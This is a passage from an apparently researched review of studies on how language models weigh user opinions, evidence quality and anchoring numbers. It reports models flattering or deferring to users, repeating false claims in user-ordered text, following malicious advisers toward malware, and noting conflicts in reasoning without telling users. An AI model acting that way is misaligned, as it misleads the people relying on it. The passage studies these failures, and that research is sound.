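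This result would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instructions. To confirm that models understood the audience and could act on it, the researchers asked them who would receive the reply and what determined the score. They also added a second task, in which a model had to choose between the words RELAY and SAFE. In one version, RELAY earned 0.8 points if the user received the reply and nothing otherwise, while SAFE earned 0.4 points in either case, so the better choice depended on whether the user received the reply. In other versions SAFE was always better, which would expose a model that chose RELAY whenever it had an audience.

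The finding counts against one account of sycophancy, in which a model works out the right answer and then hides it from a user who would dislike it. But approval may still have contributed to the behaviour. If people rewarded agreement during training, the model may have learned to agree no matter who is reading.

Both prompts also ruled out any benefit from the user's approval, so a model that cared about its score had nothing to gain from flattery, even when the user was reading. Bito and colleagues' result for GPT-5.1 suggests that this incentive could matter, since that model hardly reacted to being watched until the prompt mentioned an evaluation. If the user's rating counted toward the score, an audience effect might appear on factual questions too.

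A model may also understand an instruction without believing it. A prompt with coded routes and promises of secrecy looks like a test, so a model might answer as if someone were watching in both conditions. A one-letter reply also leaves no room for the softened wording that a model might use with a real person. The experiment is good evidence about deliberate flattery on exam questions, but weaker evidence about conversations in which the user's feelings matter.

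### Varying how strongly the user believes

Another way to isolate the user's influence is to keep the user as the only speaker and change how convinced they seem. The Pander Score of Botas and colleagues, the slope measure mentioned in connection with BASIL, does this with ordinary prose instead of exam questions. It takes five steps:

1. Two models write 32 prompts for nearly every one of 349 claims, which come from seven areas, including nutrition, history, politics and the paranormal. The imagined users are sceptics, believers or undecided.
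2. Two judge models read each prompt and rate, from 0 to 1, how far its author seems to believe the claim. An open question such as "Is the earth flat?" gets 0.5.
3. The model under test answers the prompt. It doesn't see the ratings or the researchers' wording of the claim.
4. Two judges estimate the credence that the reply expresses. They imagine a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and ask what price someone who sincerely gave this reply would consider fair.
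5. For each claim, the researchers fit a straight line that predicts the log-odds of the reply from the log-odds of the user. They average the slopes over all claims, giving more weight to claims with more usable prompts, and multiply by 100.

The researchers discard a rating if the two judges differ by more than 0.2. They also drop prompts with new evidence and prompts for which the truth of the claim doesn't matter. For example, someone who wants talking points for a debate about school uniforms has asked for one side of the argument, so a model that supplies it isn't deferring to anyone.

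Botas and colleagues score conversational prompts, which mostly seek an answer, separately from instructional ones, which assign a task such as writing a report. These are some of the scores they published in August 2026:

| Model | Conversational | Instructional |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35 | 84 |
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 24 |
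| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 18 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −4 | 12 |

Suppose GLM-5.2 is evenly balanced on a claim, and one user seems 20% sure of it while another seems 80% sure. With a slope of 0.28, the credence expressed in its replies would be 0.40 for the first user and 0.60 for the second. With the instructional slope of 0.70, it would be 0.27 and 0.73.

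All 18 models that Botas and colleagues tested scored higher on instructional prompts. In one example, when a user asked for a sign based on an exaggerated health claim, Grok 4.6 repeated the number, while Claude Fable 5 corrected it. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the models believed more of what users told them, because a model can write what someone ordered without accepting its premise, and the judges see only the text. But a sign with the exaggerated number would mislead readers whether or not the model believed it, so the instructional score matters even if it doesn't measure belief.

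An average near zero can also hide movement in both directions. Claude Fable 5 scored 17 on moral claims and 11 on paranormal ones, but −8 on contested social science and −6 on nutrition. A negative score means the model expressed less support for a claim when the user seemed surer of it. That may be a sensible way to respond to an overconfident person, since it draws attention to what they have overlooked. If the score measures belief, however, the model has no more reason to move away from a worthless opinion than toward it.

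#### When zero is the right slope

A slope of zero is ideal only if the user's opinion tells the model nothing new. If a user started at even odds and reached a credence of 0.8 through evidence the model has never seen, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of 4. The model should then add the full logarithm of that ratio to its own log-odds, which corresponds to a score of 100. If the user reached 0.8 by reading what the model has already read, the model should add nothing. GLM-5.2's conversational score of 28 is what one would expect from a model that treats the opinion of a user who seems 80% sure as new evidence, strong enough to move it from even odds to about 60%.

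Botas and colleagues defend zero as the right amount of shift by removing prompts that contain new evidence, but their check of this filter was inconclusive. Across 77 prompts, the judge and the typical human rater agreed 92% of the time about whether a prompt contained such evidence, but all of that agreement was on prompts neither flagged. The judge flagged one prompt and the raters flagged five, with none in common, which gives a kappa of about −0.02, no better than chance. The raters also found the task confusing, so it isn't clear whether they or the judge made the errors.

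If the raters were right, about 6% of the prompts that passed the screen contained evidence worth considering. A model that gave the user's opinion full weight in those prompts and none in the others would still score only about 6. That could account for most of the conversational score of Kimi K3 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but less than a quarter of GLM-5.2's.

The screen also can't detect evidence that a user has but doesn't mention. The instructions for writing prompts suggested roles such as lawyer, teacher and academic researcher, and a researcher's opinion on a claim in their own field deserves some weight even without an argument. The model has no way to detect that these opinions carry no information in the benchmark, where the writers made up sceptics and believers for every claim, whether or not it was true.

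The ranking of models depends less on the choice of judge than the scores do. Using either judge alone preserved the order except among statistically tied models, but every model's instructional score was 6 to 34 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge than with Gemini 3 Flash.

The Pander Score also has no third-party condition. Its judges treat a prompt such as "my friend says the earth is flat" as neutral because the user hasn't endorsed the claim. A model that deferred to claims from users' friends would therefore not get a higher score for it. Researchers could combine the two methods by writing each prompt twice, once with the user convinced and once with a friend equally convinced, and comparing the slopes.

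### When speakers deserve unequal weight

Users often know more than a third party. A user's account of their own symptoms, their own code or a meeting they attended should count for more than a friend's secondhand account. Suppose that on a two-option question the user is right 80% of the time and the friend 60%. Their claims warrant shifts in log-odds of 1.39 and 0.41, so the model should move 0.98 further for the user. For five of the six models in BASIL, the extra shift for the user was smaller than that. Those extra shifts look like sycophancy only if we assume that the user and the named stranger were equally well informed.

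On other questions the user probably knows less than the other person. People ask a model about things they are unsure of, and a user who says "I asked someone else" may have picked someone likely to know. A model that gave both opinions equal weight would then be giving the user's too much, but the comparison would show no deference. However, a user who reports another person's answer without endorsing it may be hinting at doubts, which is a reason to give that answer less weight. The unnamed person in the prompts of Shapira and colleagues could therefore deserve more or less trust than the user, and the wording doesn't show which.

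A researcher can remove this uncertainty by stating the same record for both speakers. In one prompt, the claim might come from a user who answered 70% of comparable questions correctly, and in another, from a colleague with the same record. The two shifts should then be equal. Both could still be too large, so the researcher should also compare each with the shift that a 70% record warrants, which is 0.85 in log-odds on a two-option question.

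## Whether models weigh the quality of evidence

Researchers can also keep the speaker and the conclusion the same and vary only how well the evidence supports that conclusion. Suppose two paragraphs of equal length argue that the Danube is 1,900 km long, and each lists the lengths of five stretches of river. The lengths add up to 1,900 km in the first paragraph but 2,850 km in the second, so the second list contradicts the conclusion. A model that updates properly should shift its estimate further toward 1,900 km after reading the first paragraph. If it shifts equally far after either one, it has responded to the presence of a list and not to its contents.

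The two versions have to match in position, length and style, since any of these could also affect a model's answer. The test requires knowing only which paragraph gives better evidence, not how far either should shift the answer. A model can therefore pass the test and still shift its answer too far in response to both.

### Impossible statistics in a group chat

In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) built a test of this kind from workplace message threads. In each thread, a senior colleague, an outside institution, an in-house analyst and a third party give different figures for the same quantity, and the model must reply with one estimate. The quantity is a company's customer retention, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

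The analyst's message comes in six versions. One gives only a number. Two describe an unsuitable method in technical language, one with statistics and one without. Three describe a sensible method, with valid statistics, no statistics, or impossible statistics.

In the retention thread, the analyst studied 2,400 accounts. The valid version gives 75% retention with a 95% confidence interval of 72 to 78%, and the impossible version gives an interval of 74.97 to 75.03%. With 2,400 accounts, sampling error alone makes the interval more than three points wide, and an interval as narrow as the impossible one would require about eight million accounts. The flaws in the other threads are harder to spot. The advertising analyst reports a p-value too small for a permutation test on 14 regions, and the disease analyst reports a correlation of 0.97 where measurement error allows about 0.75 at most. The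 two versions of the disease message differ in only two characters, but the impossible retention message also includes a p-value that the valid one lacks, so the matching isn't perfect.

Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a Source Preference Index:

SPI = (*ŷ* − *c*) / (*a* − *c*),

where *ŷ* is the model's estimate, *a* the analyst's figure and *c* the average of the other sources. A value of 0 means that the model went with the others, and 1 means that it adopted the analyst's figure. In one thread the others averaged about 82% and the analyst said 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the analyst's interval "suspicious" in its reasoning, then settled on 52 to 55%. An estimate of 52 gives (52 − 82)/(49 − 82), or 0.91, and 55 gives 0.82.

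The main results come from threads in which the analyst disagreed with everyone else. Across six models, a bare number or an unsuitable method had little influence. A sensible method moved the models most of the way toward the analyst, and adding valid statistics moved them further. Adding impossible statistics to the method had roughly 74% of the added influence of valid ones. For example, if the method alone produced an SPI of 0.40 and valid statistics raised it to 0.50, impossible statistics would raise it to about 0.47.

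Pradhan and Goley argue that impossible statistics should add nothing to a description of the method. Arguably, such statistics should make the evidence less credible, because an analyst who reports an impossible interval has either made a mistake or made it up.

### Seeing a flaw and acting on it

The models often found these flaws when they saw only the analyst's message and were told to review it as a statistician. They identified the impossible interval in 95 to 100% of reviews. Five of the six identified the impossible correlation in 75 to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 did so in only 20%. No model identified the impossible p-value in more than 23%. Pradhan and Goley counted only reviews that named the specific flaw, because all six models also criticised every valid claim.

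In the threads, the models whose reasoning was visible questioned the impossible interval only 12 to 29% of the time, and the other two flaws at most 6% of the time. After questioning the interval, they still endorsed the analyst in about half to three-quarters of cases. That can be reasonable, since a bad interval doesn't make the point estimate worthless, but it should reduce the analyst's influence somewhat.

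Whether it did depends on the thread. The next table shows the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence, averaged over threads with different amounts of agreement. If all four sources had equal weight, the analyst's share would be 25%.

| Model | Retention: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics | Disease: method only | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
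| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 62% | 46% | 61% | 69% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35% | 48% | 43% | 51% | 62% | 68% |
| Qwen3 32B | 33% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 35% | 65% | 51% | 74% | 90% | 95% |

In the retention thread, Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 gave the impossible interval almost no credit beyond what they gave the method, which is what Pradhan and Goley ask for. The disease thread is the best evidence for their view that models have an ability they don't use. There, the impossible correlation gave the analyst more influence than the valid one did in all six models, although five of them usually recognised the flaw in isolation. The advertising thread is much weaker evidence, because the models could rarely find its flaw.

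Pradhan and Goley looked for the missing signal inside Qwen and OLMo by training probes to separate valid from impossible statistics on one topic and testing them on another. The average score, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo with the message alone, but fell to 0.52 and 0.56 when the message was within a thread. This fits the idea that the models stop computing validity when they have several sources to combine, though a simple probe can miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form.

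They also tried to fix the problem with prompts. Telling models to evaluate all sources critically had almost no effect. A second prompt was a checklist naming the kinds of flaw to look for, such as an interval too narrow for the sample size. Here are the SPI values with and without it:

| Model | Impossible, no checklist | Valid, no checklist | Impossible, checklist | Valid, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
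| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The checklist made all six models better at telling valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap in trust between the two widened from 0.01 to 0.22 in Opus, for example, and from 0.10 to 0.28 in GPT-5.4. The checklist also made Opus, Sonnet and GPT-5.4 less willing to trust the analyst when the statistics were valid, but the wider gaps don't fit Pradhan and Goley's conclusion that it produced "blanket skepticism". It is still not a practical defence, because whoever writes it has to know in advance which flaws to expect.

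### Supporting, conflicting and irrelevant passages

An earlier test by Kim and colleagues, who proposed the four conditions for belief updating described above, varied the content of the evidence more crudely. They took questions about science, trivia and arithmetic with a correct supporting passage for each, then altered the passage. A conflicting passage replaced its sentences with contrary ones, and an irrelevant passage came from a different question. A "coincidental" passage reached the right answer by a guess or a vague memory. These are GPT-4o's results on 200 science questions:

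| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.925 | 73% |
| Supporting | 0.986 | 91.5% |
| Conflicting | 0.875 | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 0.861 | 70% |
| Coincidental | 0.902 | 88% |
| Supporting, with contrary sentences added | 0.977 | 90.5% |

Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-4o's confidence slightly more than conflicting ones did, though conflicting passages should lower it more. The other results are harder to interpret because each model rated its confidence in whatever answer it gave, not in one fixed claim. On arithmetic problems, conflicting passages raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's confidence from 0.74 to 0.93 while its accuracy fell from 7.8% to 2.3%. If the passages persuaded the model to adopt new answers, high confidence in those answers may be a normal response to apparently good evidence. A cleaner test would ask for the model's confidence in the same answer before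 and after it reads the passage.

Kim and colleagues also count the coincidental passages as a failure, because the models used unreliable evidence to reach the right answer. But GPT-4o was rightly less confident after a lucky guess (0.902) than after a proper explanation (0.986).

They then compared strong and weak passages that both contained the correct answer. A strong passage might cite a reputable source or a controlled experiment, while its weak counterpart might cite an anonymous post or an eyewitness. Stated confidence was higher after the strong passages (p = 0.015), but answer probabilities weren't reliably higher. This was an easier test than one with an impossible interval, because the passages described the quality of their evidence and the models didn't have to work it out.

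### False documents

Conflicting documents are common in ordinary searches. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that a quarter of open-domain questions bring up contradictory evidence even when the question is unambiguous.

Early studies found that models mostly ignored documents that contradicted what they had learned in training. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, traced this to the incoherence of the false documents. Earlier researchers had swapped one name for another, producing passages in which London was the capital of the USA and had the Washington Monument. When Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write coherent false passages instead, models usually accepted them. Given two contrary passages, GPT-4 kept its original answer in only 8.9% of the cases where it chose between the two answers. Some of this effect came from the prompt, which told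 models to answer from the evidence.

When given one passage supporting its original answer and one opposing it, GPT-4 kept that answer 65.4% of the time. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but it isn't necessarily, because two equally good passages on opposite sides cancel out, so a Bayesian would return to the original credence and usually give the original answer. Two other results are harder to reconcile with Bayesian updating. With two passages on each side, GPT-4 kept its answer 75.4% of the time, although balanced evidence should cancel regardless of the amount. Llama 2 7B kept its answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second, though the order had little effect on GPT-4.

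Current models still accept convincing false documents. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (late 2026), Luo, Rath and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 86 questions about psychology, economics and health that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model wrote a document supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question. In multiple-choice tests, the models adopted the document's answer in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted it most often. The models usually kept their own answers on FaithEval, an older benchmark with more obvious falsehoods.

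Only about a third of the replies mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. Gemini and the two open models mentioned the conflict much more often in their reasoning than in their replies, so the user would often not have learned of it. When Luo and colleagues embedded the documents in realistic tasks, such as drafting a leaflet, models flagged nearly all of the least plausible documents but only about a quarter of the most plausible ones. Some decline is reasonable, because a plausible document is better evidence. But the plausibility ratings came from the same five models, so an error that all five failed to detect would both raise a document's rating and lower the rate at which it was flagged.

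### Evidence with a known weight

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, use outcomes to estimate how much weight each piece of evidence should get. A test of only whether a model prefers good evidence to bad can't show this. The paper's benchmark contains 96,000 biological hypotheses with known results, such as that a drug lowers the activity of a gene in one type of cancer cell. The model sees results from related experiments one at a time and gives a probability for the hypothesis after each. The change in log-odds is the weight it gave to that result.

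Igoe and colleagues then check whether the weight a model gives a piece of evidence matches how much that evidence actually changes the odds that a hypothesis is true. Suppose a model quadruples its odds after a type of result that only doubles the actual odds. In log-odds, its weight is twice what it should be, which gives a calibration slope of 0.5 (1 is ideal). On average, the models updated in the right direction but too far. They gave too little weight to evidence from other drugs with the same mechanism, and Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol gave too much to genome-wide summaries that bear on the hypothesis only indirectly. Both ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three-quarters of the time, but their probabilities were no more accurate overall than always answering 0.5.

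Researchers can reverse a quality test by presenting the same evidence in two forms, which should carry equal weight. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed nine open models 64 coin tosses, either as a full sequence or as a count of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how far each model's estimate moved. If the first 64 tosses were 75% heads and 16 new ones are 25% heads, the estimate should fall to about 65%. A model that gave the first 64 tosses the weight of only nine would lower its estimate to 43%.

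Depending on the model, the 64 tosses were given the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a sequence, and 9 to 151 when presented as a count. Larger models were no closer to 64. But when the models first wrote out the counts in a reasoning step, they gave the evidence the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form. At least in this simple task, the models could weigh evidence almost correctly once they had put it in a usable form.

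### Helpful and harmful advisers

An agent that gives bad evidence too much weight can end up installing a virus. Robinson and colleagues tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 24 tasks that involved finding a safe download among real malware sites, picking the best deal among listings that included a scam, or choosing which code change fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as an adviser that had the right answer and tried either to help or to mislead the model being tested.

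Without advice, the models solved about 70% of the tasks. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and malicious advice lowered it by 40.6. When Robinson and colleagues asked the models to rate the proposed action from −1 (harmful) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was 0.54 for helpful advice and −0.47 for malicious advice. The models often followed malicious advice even though they could, at least on average, tell it apart from helpful advice.

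Robinson and colleagues tried two remedies. The simpler was a warning that the advice might be manipulative. The other was a "vigilance harness", a program around the model that separately identifies the action the adviser proposes, estimates how good it is and determines what the model would do unaided. The program also keeps a running estimate of how far to trust the adviser. When the adviser's action differs from the model's own, the program follows the advice only if this estimate exceeds the model's estimated success rate without help.

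| Change from performance without advice | No remedy | Warning | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious adviser | −40.6 points | −22.5 points | −4.2 points |
| Helpful adviser | +19.9 points | +4.3 points | +2.7 points |

Robinson and colleagues say that the harness largely keeps the benefit of good advice, but these figures show that it loses most of it. The reason lies in the settings. Trust starts at 0.5, and after a first positive rating *v* it becomes

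0.5 + *v*²/4.

A model that succeeds 70% of the time without advice would therefore follow its first piece of advice only if it rated the action above 0.89. The average rating for helpful advice, 0.54, raises trust only to 0.57. The shopping and code tasks involve a single decision, so the adviser has no chance to earn more trust later.

The harness protects agents mostly by making them ignore advisers. Based on the averages in the table, it still does better than no remedy if more than about 32% of advisers are malicious, but worse if fewer are.

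### What a model could have checked

A model can't be blamed for believing a false document it couldn't check, as long as it gives the document no more weight than similar documents usually deserve. The same standard applies to the textbook citations in the experiment by Basta and colleagues, where the user never reported what the book said.

The impossible retention interval is different because the sample size and the interval, both given in the prompt, are enough to show that something is wrong. A model that trusts the interval has therefore updated too far, even if it never did the calculation. This standard may be too strict, since nobody works out every consequence of what they read. A fairer standard would fault a model only for missing flaws that it can reliably find with little effort. Under that standard, most of the models are at fault for trusting the impossible correlation, but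 not for trusting the p-value. Even a good score in isolation may overstate what a model would notice unprompted, because an instruction to act as a statistical reviewer suggests that there is something to find.

A belief update can be warranted even if the agent skips a check that requires new information, such as a web search. Suppose an agent reads one page, becomes 80% confident that a download is safe and doesn't look for a second opinion. That confidence may be exactly right for what it has read. The agent should expect a search to leave its confidence unchanged on average, so skipping the search doesn't make the update unwarranted. Installing the file would still be reckless, given a one-in-five chance of a virus and a search that takes seconds. But if the agent skips the search because it expects to find evidence that the file is unsafe, its confidence should already be lower.

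Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, score this kind of follow-up separately from accuracy. Their "Solve" measure is the share of runs in which an agent that has noticed a conflict then makes a new tool call, never repeats an identical call and finishes the task. It counts an irrelevant search as much as a useful one, so it measures effort more than judgement. "Escalate" is the share of wrong final answers in which the agent admits to some uncertainty. Some of the more accurate agents noticed conflicts but didn't mention any doubt when their final answer was wrong. A system prompt meant to encourage such admissions often made them more common, but it also reduced accuracy.

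## When a number in the prompt is information

Sometimes the added context is a bare number, with no method or sample size for a model to check. Such a number can act as an anchor, pulling people's estimates toward it. Psychologists have studied this effect, called anchoring, since 1974, when Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment with a wheel of fortune. The wheel had numbers from 0 to 100 but always stopped at 10 or 65. After watching it spin, participants said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number shown, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65.

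The usual measure is the anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995:

index = (median estimate after the high anchor − median estimate after the low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

An index of 0 means that the anchor made no difference, and 1 means that estimates moved as far as the anchor did. For the wheel, the index is 20/55, or 0.36. Suppose two groups estimate the number of seats in a theatre, one after considering 200 and the other 1,000. If their medians are 400 and 600, the index is 200/800, or 0.25.

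### How much weight a number deserves

The index alone can't show whether the theatre groups were biased. Suppose someone thinks the theatre has 400 seats and then hears an expert's estimate. If the two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are independent, the best combined estimate is their average. That average is 300 if the expert says 200 and 700 if the expert says 1,000, so the index is 400/800, or 0.5. This is twice the theatre groups' index, even though the person combined the estimates correctly.

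Now suppose the 600 came from a random number generator, and the person knows it. The estimate should stay at 400 whatever the number is, so the right index is 0.

In both cases the new estimate has the form

(1 − *w*) × own estimate + *w* × the number,

where *w* is the weight the person gives the number. The index equals *w*, because changing the number by some amount changes the estimate by *w* times that amount. For independent, unbiased estimates the best weight is

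*w* = own error variance / (own error variance + the source's error variance),

where the error variance is the average squared error. The theatre groups' 0.25 would be right for a source whose error variance was three times their own. People who know the answer should give the number no weight, and people who have no idea should nearly copy it, provided that it comes from a source that knows something.

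*CogBias* (2026), a study of cognitive biases in language models, defines anchoring as a pull toward irrelevant values. Under that definition, a researcher has to show that the number was irrelevant before calling its influence a bias.

### Two defences of human anchoring

One defence starts from the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker's remarks to be relevant. Someone who asks, "Does the theatre have more or fewer than 1,000 seats?" seems to think 1,000 is plausible. The psychologist Norbert Schwarz argued that many experiments on judgement exploit this expectation. The researcher supplies useless information in a setting where participants have every reason to think it useful, then counts their use of it as an error.

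This explains much of the anchoring on numbers that appear in questions, but it doesn't easily explain the wheel, which participants watched spin. It also doesn't explain an experiment in which Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack had legal professionals roll dice to set a prosecutor's demand in a shoplifting case. The researchers had loaded the dice to give a total of 3 or 9. The participants' sentences averaged about five months after a 3 and about eight after a 9. A defender of Schwarz's view could reply that people still had to consider the random number as a possible answer. When people aren't asked to make that comparison, the effect is less dependable, and Noel Brewer and Gretchen Chapman called it "fragile" in 2002.

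The other defence is that adjusting an estimate takes effort, so it can make sense to stop early. Falk Lieder, Tom Griffiths and colleagues argued in a 2018 paper that anchoring reflects a rational use of limited mental resources. In their model, a person starts at the anchor and improves the estimate in small steps. Each step removes less error than the one before but takes just as long, so at some point another step isn't worth the time.

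A simplified version shows how this produces anchoring. Suppose each step halves the distance to 400, the estimate the person would reach with unlimited time, and the person wants to minimize the final error plus a penalty of 40 seats per step. Starting from 1,000, the error is 150 after two steps, 75 after three and 37.5 after four, so the totals are 230, 195 and 197.5. The person should stop after three steps, at 475. Starting from 200, the person should stop after two steps, at 350. The index is 125/800, or about 0.16, even though the person chose the best stopping point both times.

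If this account is right, people should adjust further when accuracy matters more. The evidence is mixed. Tversky and Kahneman found that paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect, and later researchers found that neither payments nor warnings reduced it reliably. But Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that payment did increase adjustment when people were sure which direction to adjust in. The account also doesn't explain why anyone would start from a number they know to be random. Strack and Mussweiler propose instead that considering whether the answer could be 1,000 brings to mind facts that fit a large number, and that those facts influence the estimate. On their view, people never adjust from the anchor, so the effect can't be defended as a way to save effort.

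### Early tests with language models

In *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, Lou and Sun (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o on 62 questions from a game in which people predict events such as share prices and the weather. The control prompt included one hint, for example that the temperature in Ottawa had been 68°F the previous Sunday. The other two prompts added a second hint, which contained a low number in one and a high number in the other. Each model answered each version 30 times.

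GPT-4's average index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people given the same questions. But the average combines two kinds of hint. In 42 questions with a relevant first hint, the second was another fact, such as a share's lowest or highest price the week before. In 12, it was a prediction, such as "Tom from PTF's prediction: 60°F" (PTF is the game's name). The differences between average answers that Lou and Sun list give GPT-4 a typical index of about 0.2 for the facts and 0.9 for the predictions. On two questions, GPT-4's and GPT-4o's answers both moved by exactly the difference between the two predictions.

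Lou and Sun describe the predictions as expert opinions and the models' response to them as bias. These labels conflict, since an expert's prediction is evidence. Giving a prediction a weight of 0.9 would be right if the forecaster's typical error were a third of the model's. That is too much weight for a stranger's guess, but perhaps not for the prediction of someone who has seen a weather forecast that the model can't look up. We can't tell from the prompt how accurate Tom is, so the bias is unproven.

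Lou and Sun also showed GPT-4 both predictions at once. On one question, GPT-4 answered 234,700 with neither prediction and about 454,000 with both. Both predictions were far above 234,700, which is good evidence that the model's own guess was too low, yet Lou and Sun treat that guess as free of bias and the higher answer as still distorted. When the two predictions fell on either side of the model's own answer, it gave nearly the same answer again, as it should if the sources are equally good.

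Telling the models to ignore the prediction did little to reduce its influence. This is a failure to follow an instruction, since a forecast is equally good evidence whether or not the user wants to use it. In the remaining eight questions, the first hint was irrelevant, such as the number of subscribers to a forum when the question was about upvotes. The second hint was still relevant (the lowest or highest number of upvotes on recent posts), so the study does not test an irrelevant anchor.

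Shaikh, Dandekar and colleagues (2024) make the same mistake more plainly in *CBEVAL*. They asked models to estimate the number of jellybeans in a hidden jar after a friend had guessed 750, with 50, 200, 800 and 1,200 as the options. Models chose 800, which Shaikh and colleagues call bias. But the friend's guess was the only evidence in the prompt and 800 was the closest option to it, so it is hard to see what else an unbiased model should have chosen.

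#### SynAnchors

*Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) introduces SynAnchors, a benchmark with two kinds of question. In 60 "semantic" questions, the model first says whether the answer is higher or lower than a given number, then gives an estimate. In 40 "numerical" questions, an unrelated statement comes first. For example, the line "The number of socks in your drawer: 939" comes before a question about how many billion trees the Amazon rainforest has.

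They sampled 100 answers per version for most models. They counted a semantic question as anchored if the high and low groups differed significantly and the index exceeded 0.4.

| Model | Semantic: average index | Semantic: anchored | Numerical: anchored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.61 | 63.0% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.39 | 38.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.28 | 31.7% | 15.0% |
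| Qwen3-235B, thinking mode | 0.32 | 33.3% | 5.0% |

The semantic results don't establish bias, because the numbers were informative. Every anchor was between half and twice the true value. For the volume of water used each year to grow avocados, the true value was 6.9 billion cubic metres and the anchors were 3.65 and 10.85. Huang and colleagues also chose questions whose answers models were unlikely to have learned. A model that repeated the anchor would never have been wrong by more than a factor of two, which may well be more accurate than its answer without the anchor. Since the model can't determine how the researchers chose the number, Schwarz's defence applies to it as much as to a person.

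The sock drawer is a much better test, and models were anchored less often there. But the measure for these questions is flawed because it averages the relative difference between answers with and without the unrelated number, in either direction. A model that answers 300 half the time and 450 the other half, whatever the prompt, would have an average relative difference of 0.21, just above the 0.2 that Huang and colleagues require. They also require a statistically significant difference, which removes most such cases, but a significant move away from the number would still count as anchoring. Qwen3's 5.0% is two questions out of 40, about as many as chance alone might produce. The smaller models' rates are too high for chance alone to explain, so irrelevant text probably did affect their answers, though not necessarily by pulling them toward the number.

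### The same number from two sources

The clearest test keeps the numbers fixed and changes only their source. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) did this with 50 factual questions, using the true value divided by 1.5 as the low number and multiplied by 1.5 as the high number. In one version, the number came from an unrelated random number generator, and the model had to say whether the answer was higher or lower, much as with the wheel. In the other, the same number came from a "reliable reference source".

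Jhang computed the index from logarithms because the quantities differed widely in size. If the true value is 900, the two numbers are 600 and 1,350. A model that estimates 700 when given 600 and 1,000 when given 1,350 has an index of ln(1,000/700) / ln(1,350/600), or 0.44.

| Model | Random generator | Reliable source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.03 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
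| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 0.03 | 0.01 |

All four models nearly ignored the random number. For Sonnet 5.5, the 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.10, well below the wheel's 0.36. A researcher who had used only the second version would have found an index of 0.49 for the same model, which looks like human-sized anchoring. Jhang also tested two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-120b, but their results were too noisy to interpret.

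It is less clear whether the response to the reliable source was the right size. The source was always wrong by a factor of 1.5, and the models often knew the answer. In a pilot, GPT-6.1 Sol seemed to know it about 80% of the time. If that rate held in the main test, a model that copied the source when it didn't know the answer and ignored it otherwise would have an average index of 0.2. GPT-6.1 Sol's index was higher, so it would also have moved toward the source on some questions it could answer unaided. That may be excessive, but someone who remembers a figure imperfectly has reason to move toward a reliable reference work. Jhang therefore treats the difference between the two versions as a measure of sensitivity to the source and does not claim that it measures accuracy.

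### When the model has nothing else to go on

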